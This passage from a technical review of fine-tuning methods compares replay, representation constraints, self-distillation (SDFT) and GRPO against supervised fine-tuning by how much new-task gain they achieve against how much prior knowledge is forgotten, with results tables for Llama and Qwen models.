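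As described earlier, replay also allowed their smallest models to train at high learning rates without much forgetting. Not every form of replay does this. In *GeRe*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on 15 tasks in succession, mixing the same 1,000 general texts into each. At a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 66.5% to 38.3% without replay and to 50.5% with it. When they tripled the rate, the score with ordinary replay fell to about 25%, no better than guessing among four options.

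The small number of texts may be the reason. The model made 225 passes through the same 1,000 texts (15 epochs on each of 15 tasks), so it could learn to predict them well without keeping its broader knowledge. Marek and colleagues instead drew replay text from the whole pretraining distribution, though their experiments with high learning rates used models about a thousandth the size.

Zhang and colleagues got better results by also constraining the model's internal representations. For each number in the last layer, they recorded whether the original model's value was unusually high, unusually low or in between, and penalised the fine-tuned model for leaving that range. At the original learning rate, this kept the general-knowledge score at 60.8% and raised average accuracy on the 15 tasks to 74.5%, compared with 39.3% for ordinary replay. A version of the method remained fairly stable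 at three times that rate.

Replay can even help with the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained models with 150 million weights on four million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. With the best share of replay, the models learned as much as they would have from up to 1.87 times as much new data without replay. Replay also improved accuracy by up to 4.5% when they taught 8B Llama models to navigate websites, and by 2% when the new material was Basque. They found replay most useful for material that is rare in pretraining, the kind that low learning rates may fail to teach. If a share $\rho$ of the training steps goes to replay, the run needs $1/(1-\rho)$ times as many steps to cover the same new data, or a third more when $\rho$ is 25%.

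### Training on the model's own outputs

Another proposed remedy is on-policy training, in which the model learns from answers it has generated itself. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why this could help. Its analysis covers only a linear model that outputs a single token, where several outputs can be equally correct and differ only in style. In this model, SFT copies the style of the training answers as well as their meaning, which can change the model's answers on earlier tasks even if every training answer is correct. Idealised reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it does not favour one correct style over another.

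Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), an on-policy method that uses the same demonstrations. In SDFT, the model being trained, called the student, answers a question without help. A slowly updated copy of the model, called the teacher, also sees the correct demonstration. The student then learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities along its own answer $\hat{y}$:

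$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t D\left(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y^*, \hat{y}_{<t}) \,\Vert\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})\right)\right]$$

When the balance rule chose the settings for both methods, the results in percentage points were:

| Model and task | SFT: gain | SFT: forgetting | SDFT: gain | SDFT: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
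| Qwen2.5-7B, Science | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ToolUse | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MBE | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Science | 26.5 | 1.3 | 29.8 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ToolUse | 7.6 | 1.6 | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MBE | 19.9 | 5.3 | 24.6 | 3.0 |

SFT is competitive with SDFT on Science and ToolUse but clearly worse on MBE, where both models learned more and forgot less with SDFT. Training the 7B model on MBE lowered its mathematics score by 19 points with SFT and by 2 with SDFT, though its instruction-following score fell by about 23 points with either method.

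Considering retention when choosing settings could either narrow or widen SDFT's lead over SFT in gain minus forgetting. On Science with the 7B model, the lead was 3.6 points when the researchers selected settings by gain alone and 0.6 when they used the balance rule. On MBE, the lead grew from 4.9 to 7.9 points, because a different setting reduced SDFT's forgetting by 3.1 points with almost no loss of gain, while SFT had no better setting.

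SDFT also tolerated a wider range of learning rates before forgetting became catastrophic. It took about 1.9 times as much computation as SFT, and Joshi and colleagues tried twice as many settings for SDFT as for SFT.

Learning rate also matters when a model learns tasks in succession. After learning Science, Qwen2.5-7B reached 64.3% on ToolUse with SFT at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, but it forgot much of the chemistry it had learned. With a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for ToolUse and a batch size of 16 instead of 32, the model retained Science and general abilities about as well with SFT as with SDFT.

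Retention alone is not enough to judge a method. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared SDFT with SFT on four models. After ToolUse training, SDFT preserved old abilities better than SFT in three of them. In one of these, Llama-3.1-8B, SDFT kept the average on old tasks at 66.0%, but accuracy on ToolUse fell from 52.6% to 35.1%. Averaged over four new tasks, SDFT learned less than SFT in every model.

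Zhu and colleagues also tested a version that keeps the informed teacher but trains on the demonstration instead of the student's own answer. On average it learned more than SFT in all four models, and it forgot slightly less after ToolUse training. Some of self-distillation's benefit may therefore come from the teacher's probabilities, which let the model keep plausible alternatives to each target token.

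Joshi and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. GRPO generates several answers to each prompt, scores them and makes the better ones more probable. The table uses the low-rate SFT runs described earlier, again in percentage points:

| Model and task | SFT: gain | SFT: forgetting | GRPO: gain | GRPO: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 12.1 | −0.6 | 12.0 | 1.2 |
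| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 18.2 | 1.6 | 21.4 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 6.2 | 2.7 | 8.7 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | 24.6 | 3.9 | 21.6 | 0.3 |

GRPO's gain minus forgetting was 16 to 34 points higher than that of the SFT runs with a high learning rate. Compared with the SFT runs with a low learning rate, GRPO was 2 points lower on MMLU with the 8B model and 0.6 to 5.1 points higher in the other three cases. The 5.1-point lead was on MMLU with the 1B model, where GRPO learned more and forgot almost nothing.

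The high-rate comparisons were biased toward GRPO, because the SFT runs used learning rates 10 to 20 times GRPO's $5 \times 10^{-6}$. Much of the apparent benefit of on-policy training could therefore have come from smaller steps. The low-rate comparison is biased toward SFT, because Joshi and colleagues tuned SFT's settings for better retention but ran GRPO at only one setting per case. Tuning GRPO the same way might widen its lead.
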